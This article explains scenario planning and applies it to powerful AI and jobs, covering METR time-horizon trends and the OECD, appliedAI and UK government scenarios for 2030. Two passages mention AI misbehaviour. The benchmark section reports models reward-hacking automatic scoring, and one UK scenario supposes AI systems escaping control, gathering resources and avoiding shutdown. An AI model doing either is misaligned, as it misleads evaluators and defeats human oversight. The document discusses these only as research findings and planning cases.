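# Scenario Planning for Powerful AI That Automates Work

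## What scenario planning is and how it differs from forecasting

Scenario planning is a way to prepare for decisions whose consequences are too far off to predict well. Planners write a few contrasting accounts of the future and ask how each of their options would turn out in every one. Governments and armed forces adopted the method in the 1950s, and large companies followed about twenty years later. More recently, governments, economists, investors, forecasters and journalists have applied it to artificial intelligence (AI), particularly AI that could do much of the work people are now paid to do.

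A scenario is a coherent account of one way the future could go, which planners write to test decisions, not to predict what will happen. *Defining scenario* (Spaniol, 2018) compared more than 400 full and partial definitions and found that the field largely agrees on what the word means, despite complaints of confusion. *Advanced AI* (Özcan, Juijn and colleagues, 2025) describes the Plateau, one of five futures from the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank in Brussels. In this scenario, developers run out of high-quality training data, investors lose interest in ever-larger projects, and small, cheap models spread onto phones and laptops. Someone who doubts that the Plateau will happen can still use it by asking which of today's plans would look foolish if it did.

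A forecast is a claim about what will happen, with a date or a probability, that can turn out wrong. The Centre for Future Generations, in describing its methods, cites a forecast from Metaculus, a website that pools its users' predictions. The forecast was about RE-Bench, a set of seven machine-learning research tasks on which a score of 1 equals a strong reference solution. The best AI score in 2024 was 0.75, and the median user expected 1.21 by the end of 2025. Readers could check that forecast once the year ended, but they can't check the Plateau scenario in the same way because it was not presented as a prediction. Some works combine features of scenarios and forecasts. AI 2027, for example, is a single detailed story of very fast progress, written as a scenario but with dates like those in a forecast.

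A critical uncertainty is a factor that strongly affects the outcome but whose course is unknown. Whether AI will speed up AI research is the obvious example, since faster research would produce better AI, which could speed up research again. Several of the futures also depend on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at most or all cognitive tasks, though definitions differ. In the Centre for Future Generations' *The future of AI*, the web edition of the five scenarios, fast progress leads toward "fully autonomous, general-purpose AI agents", while in the Plateau scenario general intelligence never arrives.

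Capability and diffusion are easy to confuse, and much of the disagreement about AI and jobs comes from confusing them. Capability is what an AI system can do when tested, whether or not anyone uses it for that. The centre counts automated AI research as achieved once AI agents could make the whole research process at least three times faster, even if no company deploys them. Diffusion is the spread of a technology into use by firms, governments and households. The centre's marker for rapid uptake is a billion people using AI every week. Software that can do an accountant's work does not displace accountants until firms install it, check it and reorganise around it.

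### From RAND to Shell

Herman Kahn did more than anyone to popularize the word "scenario". He was a strategist at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute with close ties to the military. He and Anthony Wiener defined a scenario as a hypothetical sequence of events that draws attention to causes and decision points, and *Polyscene* (Abdelwahed, Espasa and Meneguzzi, 2026) still uses that definition. France had a parallel school, *La Prospective*, which Crawford traces to the philosopher Gaston Berger.

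Pierre Wack brought the method into business at Royal Dutch Shell. The company's planners, like most people in oil, expected supply to keep growing without a crisis. In 1972 Wack's group considered that view alongside futures in which the producing states restricted supply. When the embargo came in October 1973, Shell's managers had already thought through a similar disruption. The episode made the method famous. *Effect of Scenario Planning on Field Experts' Judgment of Long-Range Investment Decisions* (Phadnis, Caplice and colleagues, 2014) states that by 1981, 38% of the Fortune 1000 companies reported using it.

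### Does it improve decisions?

Shell's success is poor evidence that scenario planning works, because nobody knows how Shell would have done without it, or how many firms planned just as carefully for crises that never came. Reviewers have repeatedly criticized the evidence. Frith and Tapinos (2020) find that most of the literature asserts that scenario planning works but rarely shows how any recommended step leads to a result. *Towards a (Pragmatic) Science of Strategic Intervention* calls the published success stories "extremely weak from a scientific standpoint". One field study linked scenario planning with faster growth and higher profits, but Phadnis and colleagues point out that strong firms may be the ones that can afford planners.

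Their own field experiments are among the better tests. American transport agencies had to rank possible investments in roads, railways and ports over thirty years, and asked executives, officials and other specialists to help. Each expert judged the investments before the exercise, again after a session on a single scenario, and a third time after seeing the results from all the scenarios. Between the first round and the last, 55% of the judgments changed at a state transport department and almost 70% at an ocean port. Average confidence at the port hardly changed (0.811 before, 0.814 after). Experts rated an investment more favorably if it had proved useful in their scenario and less favorably if it had not, and afterwards they preferred more flexible ways of investing. The experiments had no control group because the agencies wanted everyone's advice, so some of the change may come from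 a day of discussion rather than from the scenarios.

*Overcoming strategic persistence* (Healey and Hodgkinson, 2024) reports a laboratory study of scenario planning in which players ran a simulated business whose successful strategy stopped working. Players who had imagined several futures for the industry were more likely to believe in a new strategy and so to switch. The exercise helped less when a player had done very well with the old strategy, which is a limitation because successful organisations are the most likely to need help switching.

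A case from NASA fits that finding. *Scenario Planning for Strategic Decision-Making, Learning, and Managing Uncertainty* (Chermack, Crawford and colleagues, 2026) recounts how leaders at the Johnson Space Center rejected a set of scenarios in 2006, many of them convinced that commercial human spaceflight was unrealistic. The idea of working with private partners still later shaped the centre's strategy. The article, written by scholars who favour the method, also reports on 24 large Australian companies that publish climate scenarios. Most gave little detail on how they had built the scenarios or what they had decided as a result.

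There is fair evidence that scenarios change what people think, and some evidence that they make people more willing to keep options open. There is almost no evidence that the resulting decisions turn out better. Such evidence would be hard to get, because a thirty-year investment succeeds or fails for many reasons besides the workshop that preceded it.

### Building a set from two axes

The most common method starts with a list of everything that might shape the outcome. The planners strike out what is unimportant or already settled, pick the two critical uncertainties that remain most open, and define two opposite outcomes for each. This gives four combinations, and the planners write a story for each one worth developing. Abdelwahed and colleagues illustrate this with a simplified version of Shell's problem, in which the oil cartel either holds together or splits, and the region either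 stays at peace or goes to war. War with a united cartel leads to the embargo, while peace with a split cartel leads to continued growth. They don't develop the other two combinations because they consider them less instructive.

For AI, the Centre for Future Generations uses a vertical axis for the speed of progress, from gradual to fast, and a horizontal axis for the concentration of development, from many competing developers to a single dominant one. The table places the five futures using the growth the centre assumes in computing power for the largest training run and its descriptions of who builds the AI.

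| Future | Starting growth in the largest training run, per year | Who develops the most advanced AI |
|---|---|---|
| Plateau | 2.5 times | Many developers, with open and local models flourishing |
| Big AI | 3 times | A handful of dominant American firms |
| Diplomacy | 3.25 times | Tightly controlled in one ending, open to renewed competition in the other |
| Arms Race | 3.25 times | State-backed efforts in the United States and China |
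| Takeoff | 3.5 times | Varies: one ending spreads development across many countries |

The positions are rough. Özcan and colleagues call their own placement "necessarily approximate", and the centre warns that computing power and capability do not increase at the same rate. The growth also slows over time in every future, and it slows fastest in the Plateau.

The axes help readers understand the scenarios but played little part in creating them. The centre began with 25 factors, kept nine that seemed important and reasonably independent of one another, and phrased each as a yes-or-no question. Nine questions allow 512 combinations. The team discarded combinations it judged inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant, grouped the rest into about ten storylines, and worked with about twenty outside experts to revise them into five futures with two endings each. Planners call this method morphological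 analysis, and the British government also used it for its 2030 scenarios. It can handle more factors than two axes can, but it requires many judgment calls that readers have to take on trust.

One of those calls was to drop rapid uptake and job loss from the centre's nine core factors, because it judged that they follow largely from what AI can do. This matters for readers concerned mainly with work, since it leaves little room for a future in which AI advances quickly but employers are slow to use it. The centre also stopped adding material in April 2025, apart from late revisions, so everything in the set about 2026 is imagined.

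### Choosing a policy that survives several futures

Scenarios are useful when someone compares options across them. A robust policy does acceptably well in several scenarios, though it may not be the best in any. Phadnis and colleagues had their transport experts look for a similar quality in investments, which had to be useful in all or most scenarios and wasteful in none.

In an invented example, a labour ministry must decide now how much help to prepare for workers whom AI may displace. AI may spread slowly or fast, and the ministry can do nothing, run a pilot programme or launch a full one. Losses are in arbitrary units. Regret is the ministry's loss minus the smallest loss it could have had in the same future.

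| Option (invented figures) | Loss, slow future | Loss, fast future | Regret, slow | Regret, fast | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 100 | 0 | 90 | 90 |
| Pilot programme | 5 | 40 | 5 | 30 | 30 |
| Full programme | 40 | 10 | 40 | 0 | 40 |

Doing nothing leads to the smallest loss if AI spreads slowly, and the full programme does if it spreads fast. The pilot is not the best choice in either case, but it has the smallest maximum regret, 30. A ministry can work this out without judging which future is more likely.

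If the ministry can estimate the probability *p* of the fast future, it can also compare the options by expected loss. The expected loss is 100*p* for doing nothing, 5 + 35*p* for the pilot and 40 − 30*p* for the full programme. The pilot beats doing nothing when *p* is above 5/65, or about 8%, and beats the full programme when *p* is below 35/65, or about 54%. An official who puts the fast future at 10% and a colleague who puts it at 50% should both fund the pilot, so the ministry can choose using a rough probability instead of a firm prediction.

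How rough the probability estimate can be depends on the stakes. If a fast future would cost an unprepared country 1,000 instead of 100, the pilot would be worth having at any probability above about half a percent. In that case, the ministry might learn more from studying the potential damage than from arguing about when that future would arrive.

### The case against leaving out the odds

Choosing the option with the smallest maximum regret can also mislead the ministry, because the rule ignores how likely each future is. Suppose the fast future has a one-in-a-thousand chance of happening. The pilot still has the smallest maximum regret, but its expected loss is about 5, compared with 0.1 for doing nothing. Critics say that readers of scenarios make the same mistake, because five stories of similar length, presented side by side without probabilities, look about equally likely.

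Granger Morgan, an engineer who has studied the record of energy forecasts, thinks detailed storylines often leave people overconfident, with too narrow an idea of what could happen. He points to the availability heuristic, the tendency to judge an event more likely the more easily it comes to mind. Adding details to a story can make it easier to imagine, but each one makes the whole story less likely. A story that requires five events, each with a 70% chance given the ones before, has about a one in six chance of coming true. Wright, O'Brien and colleagues view scenario planning more favorably, but in *Scenario Planning and Foresight* they also accept that its tools can narrow what managers anticipate.

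The Centre for Future Generations' scenarios leave out a future with powerful, freely downloadable models and no large-scale misuse, "not because it is unlikely" but because misuse matters more to policymakers. That is a sensible way to choose scenarios for a planning exercise, but it means readers can't judge how likely an alarming future is from the number of alarming futures in the set.

Planners reply that so many futures are possible that one can speak only of their plausibility, not their probability, as Tetlock and Scoblic (2021) summarise the argument. The centre considered assigning likelihoods but decided against it, so that policymakers would attend to each future and the decisions leading there. This reasoning has some merit, since no one has a run of past AI transitions from which to count frequencies, and an official who sees "5%" may stop reading. NASA's managers in 2006 would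 presumably have given commercial human spaceflight a very low probability, which would have made it easier for them to ignore.

Still, the reply is a better reason to be modest about probabilities than to omit them. A ministry that weighs expected losses and funds the pilot has in effect given the fast future a probability between 8% and 54%, even if no one wrote it down. Writing the range down at least lets others challenge it. *A Better Crystal Ball* (Scoblic and Tetlock, 2020) proposes combining the two methods, using scenarios to broaden the range of futures considered and forecasts to estimate how likely they are. RAND, Kahn's old institution, has since developed a version with Metaculus. *Integrated Strategic Forecasting* focuses on drivers that are both important and uncertain, and involves forecasters, subject experts and the people who will use the results.

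The RE-Bench forecast is a small example of what that adds. The centre used the Metaculus median of 1.21 as its 2025 value for Takeoff, the fastest of its five scenarios, and gave its other fast scenarios slightly lower values. The median forecast for that year was therefore at the top of the centre's range, not the middle. One benchmark in one year is weak evidence about 2029, but a minister given five scenarios without probabilities would have wanted to know this.

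## From capability trends to a range of futures

Many planners who want to project AI's capabilities to 2028 or 2030 now start with the time horizon, which is the length of task an AI system can complete at a stated success rate, usually 50%. Task length is measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. METR, an American nonprofit that tests advanced AI systems, introduced the measure in March 2025, and AI 2027 plots its scenario on a similar scale. Planners then have to decide how fast the horizon will keep growing, and defensible choices lead to very different futures.

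### How METR measures a time horizon

METR first measures how long tasks take people. According to its results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, it hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, and asks them to finish self-contained tasks as quickly as they can. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the times for successful attempts, which gives less weight to a very slow attempt than an ordinary average would. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) uses 228 tasks, some of them from RE-Bench, the set of research tasks in the Metaculus forecast.

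METR then gives an AI model the software tools it needs and has it try each task six times. Next, as Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* explains, it fits a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that relates the chance of success to the logarithm of the task's length. One way to write the curve is

p(L) = 1 / (1 + (L/h)^k)

where *p* is the chance of success on a task of length *L*, and *k* sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When *L* equals *h*, the chance is exactly one half, so *h* is the 50% time horizon.

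A 12-hour horizon refers to how long the tasks take people, not how long the AI works. AI systems usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. The 50% success rate is an average across tasks, so the chance of success on a particular 12-hour task can be much higher or lower. For example, METR once estimated the horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5 at 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

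METR also times people who are new to each task, like freelancers on their first day. Someone who already knew the project would often finish sooner, so a 12-hour task in METR's tests may take an experienced employee much less time.

### One formula and three futures

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), METR's original paper in its current version, found that the horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and perhaps faster since 2024. If the doubling time stays constant, the horizon after *t* days is

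h(t) = h0 × 2^(t/d)

where *h0* is the horizon at the start and *d* is the doubling time in days. Claude Opus 4.6, which the American company Anthropic released in February 2026, is a convenient starting point. *AI Time Horizons Double Every Seven Months, METR Study Shows* (2026) gives its horizon as about 12 hours. The end of 2027 comes 694 days after its release.

METR's January 2026 data give three doubling times, depending on the year the fit begins. The table shows the formula's results for each, and the last column shows when the horizon would reach 160 hours, about a month of full-time work.

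| Models included in the fit | Doubling time | Doublings by end of 2027 | Horizon at end of 2027 | Horizon reaches 160 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196.5 days | 3.5 | About 140 hours | February 2028 |
| Since 2023 | 130.8 days | 5.3 | About 475 hours | June 2027 |
| Since 2024 | 88.6 days | 7.8 | About 2,700 hours | January 2027 |

At 40 hours a week, these horizons come to three and a half weeks, almost three months and well over a year. A labour ministry would plan for software that handles substantial pieces of a project if it used the first figure, and for software that carries out whole projects if it used the last. The scenario therefore depends on the period used to fit the trend, even though all three lines come from the same organisation's measurements.

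The three fits differ twentyfold on the horizon at the end of 2027, but the dates in the last column, when the horizon reaches a working month, differ by only about thirteen months. Those dates are more useful for someone deciding when a retraining programme has to be ready.

Each fitting period has a weakness. The long one includes earlier scores for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, because METR did not retest these old models on its new tasks. The period since 2024 covers the models planners care about most, but there are few of them. *METR time horizons now 10x/year*, a post on the forum LessWrong, notes that METR's first hint of a faster trend was based on only six data points.

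The forecast also depends on the choice of tasks. For models since 2023, the time horizon doubled every 165 days on METR's old tasks and every 131 days on its new ones, mainly because the new tasks lowered the scores of early GPT-4 models and raised those of recent models. The formula gives a time horizon of about 220 hours at the end of 2027 with the old tasks and 475 hours with the new ones.

Experience so far is evidence against the slowest projection. In *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, a METR employee describes forecasts they made in early 2026, when the best measured horizon was about five hours. The trend since 2019 implied somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of the year. Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours within weeks, and the employee concluded that the forecasts had been much too conservative.

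*WeirdML time horizons* finds a doubling time of 4.8 months on a different set of machine-learning tasks, which falls between the middle and slow fits. It puts the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 at 38 hours, three times METR's figure. Language models rather than people estimated how long those tasks would take a human, so the 38-hour estimate is less trustworthy than the growth rate. The fit to data since 2023 is the most reasonable starting point for a plan, and the other two fits are serious alternatives.

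### Beyond the longest tasks

METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks, and every horizon in the table is far above that. Only 5 of the 228 tasks take people 16 hours or more. METR had timed people on only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more and estimated the length of the others. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* reports that an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview scored "at least 16 hours", with a 95% confidence interval of 8.5 to 55 hours. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) described the expanded set as already "nearly saturated", meaning that the best models could do almost everything in it.

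Longer tasks would help, but even with perfect data, it is not obvious what a 2,700-hour horizon would mean. Most work that takes months involves other people, but none of METR's tasks involve back-and-forth with a human. For this reason, METR (2026) concludes in a note on the measure's limitations that there is no right answer to whether an AI with a three-year horizon could replace someone on a three-year project who gets regular feedback from a manager, or could do the whole job unaided.

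The horizon may also not keep growing exponentially. METR thinks there is a good argument that it will eventually grow faster than that, because an AI that could do everything people can would have no upper limit on the length of tasks it could finish. Even small changes in the doubling time have a large effect. If the horizon starts at 12 hours and doubles every 130.8 days, it reaches about 475 hours at the end of 2027. If each doubling instead takes 10% less time than the one before, it reaches about 1,740 hours, and if each takes 10% longer, about 265. When the doublings shorten by 10%, the formula also reaches infinity in September 2029, because the doubling times add up to a finite total. METR says there is little data on how far growth would depart from an exponential, and that the timelines model from AI Futures, the group behind AI 2027, is highly sensitive to this.

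Past growth may also exaggerate the trend. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed METR's 228 tasks with results from 26 AI systems. He found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally hard for AI, but that difficulty rises steadily with length above 30 minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. The best models passed through the easier range between 2023 and early 2025, a period included in both of the faster fits. This may explain some of the fast growth in those fits, but it can't explain the later growth from one hour to twelve.

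### Reliability and cheating

Few employers would accept work that fails half the time. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), the earlier version of METR's paper, found that 80% horizons were about one-fifth as long as 50% horizons. At that ratio, Claude Opus 4.6 would complete tasks of about 2.4 hours 80% of the time. Extending the same curve to 99% success gives a horizon of about three and a half minutes. METR does not report 99% horizons, however, because it would need many more short tasks to measure them accurately.

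METR finds that the 50% and 80% horizons grow at similar rates, so requiring higher reliability mostly delays when AI reaches a given level of ability. The fivefold gap between the two is 2.3 doublings. An employer who needs 80% success would therefore wait about seven months longer than one who accepts 50% under the fastest fit, or about fifteen months longer under the slowest. The wait would be years for work that needs near-perfect reliability, unless people check the results.

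The scores also depend on how METR treats cheating. Models sometimes satisfy the automatic scoring without doing the task, which researchers call reward hacking. METR looks for suspicious runs using language models, keyword searches and manual checks, and then several people review those runs and change scores where necessary. If this review lowered a model's success rate on 12-hour tasks from 50% to 40%, its horizon would drop from 12 hours to about 7.5 on a curve as steep as the one used above. The horizon of a model that cheats often can therefore differ considerably depending on what reviewers count as a success.

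### From test tasks to ordinary work

METR chose tasks with clear instructions and results that a computer can check, and most jobs have neither. METR found that AI did worse on messier tasks, and that performance dropped substantially when people judged the work as a whole instead of relying on automatic tests. In one comparison on SWE-bench, a set of software problems, human maintainers rejected half of the AI-written changes that had passed the tests.

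Software may also be an unusually favourable field for AI. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) looked at areas including self-driving and operating a computer through its screen. It found similar exponential trends but very different time horizons, and METR expects horizons across all economically valuable work to vary by several orders of magnitude. A planner can't apply the 475 hours in the table to nursing, teaching or law.

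Recent data from AI companies show how large the gap between benchmark-based estimates and performance on real work can be, even in software. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam calculates from company figures that AI succeeds 80% of the time on real research tasks that take people about nine minutes at Google and sixteen at OpenAI. The OpenAI figure includes his upward adjustment for unclear instructions and faulty tools. Estimates that extend METR's trend using a general index of AI ability are 33 times higher than the OpenAI figure and 41 times higher than the Google one. METR's test subjects work more slowly than specialists who know the project, which could explain part of the gap, but Naam notes that estimates of this effect only go up to about tenfold, which isn't enough to explain all of it.

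Naam's other claim, that real-world ability is growing much more slowly than the trend, depends on the success rate used to measure it. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that between March and October 2026 its agents' success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. The agents did better on the longer tasks in October than on tasks half that length in March, so at that modest success rate the horizon more than doubled in seven months, at least as fast as METR's slowest fit. Naam finds slow growth at 80% success. Both can be right if AI is learning to finish some long tasks but keeps failing at a share of short ones, which would favour employers who can afford to check and discard bad work.

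Success rates also varied greatly by type of task. OpenAI's agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but only 25% at writing code for the systems that run its models. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models on actual work at Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress. None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, including the two that lead Epoch's own capabilities index.

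METR has begun to test such work directly, and published its latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), on 20 November. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays an MIT Technology Review report, describes much longer and more open-ended tasks than before. Some abilities were still improving exponentially, but the models were weaker on tasks that called for judgment. When METR asked them to design new tests of AI, its staff found none of the designs useful, and the models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These results fit a scenario in which AI takes over programming within two years better than one in which it takes over whole research departments.

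### What could bend the trend

Computing power is the most obvious constraint. Part of the recent speed came from reinforcement learning, in which developers train a model by rewarding successful attempts. *METR time horizons now 10x/year* forecasts that growth will slow in 2026 or 2027, once this training takes up a sizable share of computing budgets. Developers can multiply the amount of training several times over while its share is small, but once the share is large, doing so requires more chips, buildings and electricity.

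A rough calculation shows how much slower growth in computing power could matter. In the Centre for Future Generations' scenarios, the computing power used in the largest training run grows 3.5 times a year at the start of Takeoff and 2.5 times a year at the start of the Plateau. If each doubling of the horizon requires the same multiple of computing power, and the horizon doubles every 130.8 days at the faster rate, it would double about every 179 days at the slower rate. The horizon at the end of 2027 would then be about 180 hours instead of about 475. The calculation leaves out better training methods, which could make up some of the difference.

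AI itself may be supplying some of those methods. METR worked inside Anthropic from August to October 2026 to find out how much the company's models were speeding up its research. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's conclusion that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR very tentatively attributed about 80% of the speed-up to the use of AI, and was confident that faster growth in computing power was not the cause. It also saw no evidence of a major obstacle in the next 12 months, but had little confidence in this.

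Outsiders can't check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers. The economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, whose analysis Naam cites, find that faster growth in spending and other inputs explains much of the acceleration. METR also warns that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make any later period look fast by comparison. The finding is a good reason to plan for shorter doubling times, but it doesn't establish them.

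### The OECD's four paths to 2030

The formula's results for the start of 2030 are hard to interpret. Starting from 12 hours in February 2026, the slowest fit reaches about a year of full-time work, the middle one more than eleven years, and the fastest about 420 years. No single worker does a 420-year task, so a planner looking that far ahead needs another way to describe what AI can do.

The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries that advises governments on policy, describes a range of abilities instead. Its working paper *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* (Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues, February 2026) sets out four paths. Progress stalls in the first, slows in the second, continues at roughly its recent pace in the third and accelerates in the fourth. The paths are meant to give governments a baseline for studying the effects of AI.

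The paper's evidence comes from expert views and the OECD's AI Capability Indicators, which are still in a trial version. The indicators compare AI with people on five-level scales in nine areas, such as language, problem solving, social interaction and handling objects, so AI can score high in one area and low in another. This unevenness matters a great deal for jobs, but a time horizon based on software tasks can't show it. An accountant's work depends mostly on language and reasoning, while a plumber also needs to see, reach and grip in cramped spaces. If AI moved up two levels in language and none in handling objects, the two occupations would face very different futures.

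The four paths depend on different conditions. A stall would require current methods to stop producing gains, however much developers spend. Progress could slow merely because computing power, data or investment became scarcer. For the current trend to continue, companies would have to keep finding both more computing power and better ways to use it. An acceleration would probably require AI to take over enough of AI research to keep shortening the doubling time.

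The OECD calls all four paths plausible, and there is some evidence for each. AI's problems with judgment and reliability are consistent with a slowdown, and perhaps with a stall in the areas that matter most for jobs. METR's longer trend supports continuation, and its findings at Anthropic support acceleration. A stall has become harder to defend since February, because the best models have kept improving and METR saw no major obstacle in the year ahead. It remains possible later in the decade, when each further step will cost more. A path can be plausible without being likely, and this also applies to the Centre for Future Generations' five futures.

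### appliedAI's three speeds

The appliedAI Institute, a German nonprofit that promotes the use of AI in Europe, partly fills that gap. Its *Preparing for the Age of AI* (2026) offers decision-makers three projections of how fast AI will progress over the next 36 months. The institute presents them as "not a prediction, but preparation across plausible futures", yet the full study, *AI Scenarios for Europe*, also assesses the probability of each. The study then describes the forces that drive progress and the likely effects, and lists possible measures, so that readers can follow the reasoning from a given speed of progress to an action.

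Both organisations make the speed of AI progress the main difference between their futures, but appliedAI looks less far ahead, at three years. That is close to the planning period of many companies, and it limits how far an error can compound. Even so, over 36 months the time horizon would grow by a factor of about 48 under the slowest of METR's three fits, 330 under the middle one and 5,300 under the fastest.

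With three scenarios, busy readers may also take the middle one as the forecast and ignore the others. The OECD's four scenarios have no exact middle. Published probabilities reduce the problem by showing whether the middle projection is the most likely. Neither set of scenarios for AI progress establishes how soon employers will use what AI can do, and those who regard AI as a normal technology expect that to take much longer.

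The institute also revises its outlook as evidence arrives. It uses AI to collect news and other signals, and its experts review the results. The version of 6 August 2026 predates METR's work at Anthropic and its November tests, either of which could change the probabilities.

Regular revision is valuable because the three fits diverge quickly. Six months after the horizon reaches 12 hours, they give about 23, 32 and 50 hours. A planner who checks twice a year could start to tell the fits apart long before 2030, but only if someone has built tests with enough tasks of these lengths.

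## The British government's five scenarios for 2030

The OECD and appliedAI scenarios differ mainly in how fast AI progresses. The British government's scenarios also differ in who controls AI, how safe it is and how it affects jobs. Officials wrote the first set, the Government Office for Science's *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2024), in 2023 to inform the AI Safety Summit that Britain hosted that November, but they published it only in April 2025. The Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) replaced it on 15 June 2026. The office, which advises ministers on scientific evidence, produced the new set with the technology department and the AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI. The office hopes every department will plan from the same five scenarios.

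### From 32 combinations to five scenarios

More than 70 experts from industry, universities and government contributed to the first set of scenarios. The office listed 27 uncertainties about AI and grouped them under five headings: capability, ownership and access, safety, level of use, and geopolitics. It then described two extreme but plausible outcomes for each heading. For capability, the outcomes are AI that still answers requests under human supervision in 2030 and an early form of AGI that sets its own goals and improves itself. The office defines AGI as human-level or better performance across most cognitive tasks. Two outcomes for each of the five headings give 32 combinations.

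The office reduced that number with morphological analysis, which tests outcomes in pairs to see whether they could occur together. Five axes form ten pairs, and each pair of axes has four possible pairings of outcomes, so there are 40 pairings to judge. Rejecting one pairing removes the eight combinations that contain it. Rejecting two pairings that involve four different axes removes 14 combinations rather than 16, because two contain both pairings. The office cut the list to 13 this way, and experts then voted to help choose the five most diverse and interesting.

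The method makes planners check that a story is coherent before they write it, but its results depend heavily on a few judgments. In 2023, the experts thought that low international cooperation fitted best with less safe AI. If they had ruled out low cooperation with safe AI, the office could not have included its main unemployment scenario, in which AI mostly works as intended and countries barely cooperate.

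The Government Office for Science called the first five scenarios Unpredictable Advanced AI, AI Disrupts the Workforce, AI "Wild West", Advanced AI on a Knife Edge and AI Disappoints. AI Disappoints became outdated fastest. In that scenario, AI still struggles with multi-step tasks in 2030, and a collapse in AI investment causes a brief financial crisis in 2025. But by June 2026 the office was describing AI systems that already worked with high autonomy, and it reported that outside funding for AI companies had grown by more than 200% in 2025. Officials therefore can't use the scenario to test much.

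### A separate axis for jobs

For the 2026 edition, the Government Office for Science rewrote all the scenarios and the evidence behind them. It kept the five uncertainties with small changes and added a sixth, labour displacement, which it had previously treated as part of the "level of use" uncertainty. It also replaced the two extremes on each axis with scores from 1 to 5.

| Scenario | Capability | Distribution and access | Security | Adoption | Labour displacement | Global cooperation |
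|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | 1 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Open Frontier | 1 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Augmented Growth | 3 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 2 | 5 |
| Transformation Economy | 3 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Take-Off | 5 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 1 |

A 5 for distribution means that many companies and countries compete at the forefront of AI and that freely downloadable models are about as good as private ones. A 5 for security means that AI does what its operators intend and that serious misuse is rare. The scores are relative to what could plausibly happen by 2030, so even a capability score of 1 means much better AI than in 2026. They are also approximate. For example, an annex gives Slow Burn a 2 for access, while the scenario itself has a 3.

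The new axis separates how widely people use AI from what it does to their jobs. Augmented Growth and Take-Off both score 4 for adoption, but Augmented Growth scores 2 for labour displacement and Take-Off scores 5, a difference the 2023 axes could not have shown.

The office also concluded that widespread job losses would require many more firms to adopt AI than it had first assumed. In AI Disrupts the Workforce, fairly narrow systems automated accounting, taxis and freight, and adoption scored 3. In Transformation Economy, the scenario that replaced it, adoption scores 5.

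### Two futures in which progress slows

AI is equally capable in Slow Burn and Open Frontier. It writes nearly all code and beats experts at tasks whose results a computer can check, but struggles with open-ended work, original ideas and judgment. Progress slows after 2028 in both scenarios. In Slow Burn, the causes are limited computing power, a shortage of good data for specialised work and the limits of current AI designs. In Open Frontier, international conflict disrupts the supply of chips.

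In Slow Burn, AI spreads at about the pace of electricity in the early twentieth century. Firms worry about reliability and legal liability, much of the public is hostile, and the economy gains little. Most job losses are in junior and routine roles in fields such as software, customer service and accountancy, though people who lose those jobs often take large pay cuts. A market correction in 2028 slows growth temporarily, and AI companies then compete on price, which keeps AI affordable. Cyber defences generally keep up with attacks. China narrows the American lead.

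Open Frontier has similar AI but more disruption. Free models nearly match private ones, so firms can adapt them cheaply, and AI spreads at about the speed of the early internet. More countries and companies share in the gains, but technology, finance and professional services firms lay off junior staff and some middle managers. Most of those laid off find new work, often for less money. The world splits into American and Chinese spheres of influence, and China becomes the main supplier outside the United States and Europe.

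This scenario also best shows why slow progress doesn't guarantee safety. Although it has the lowest capability score of the five, criminals and governments use AI to run cyber campaigns that last for weeks, and some AI systems escape their operators' control, gather resources and avoid being shut down.

### Two economies with the same AI

In both the Augmented Growth and Transformation Economy scenarios, AI matches an average person at most cognitive tasks. It can do most of what a remote worker does and complete projects that would take an experienced person a month or longer. Yet unemployment is stable in one scenario and as high as in a recession in the other.

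In the Augmented Growth scenario, people still check results, deal with clients and set strategy. Laws and social expectations keep them involved, and a shortage of computing power limits how much work firms can automate. About half of businesses use AI, compared with roughly a quarter of British firms in 2026. Most use it to produce more rather than to cut staff. Wages grow as fast as they did in the 2000s, and higher spending creates work in industries such as hospitality and construction. Several American companies lead the field. Dangerous incidents have persuaded allied countries to agree on safety standards, though other countries follow them only in part.

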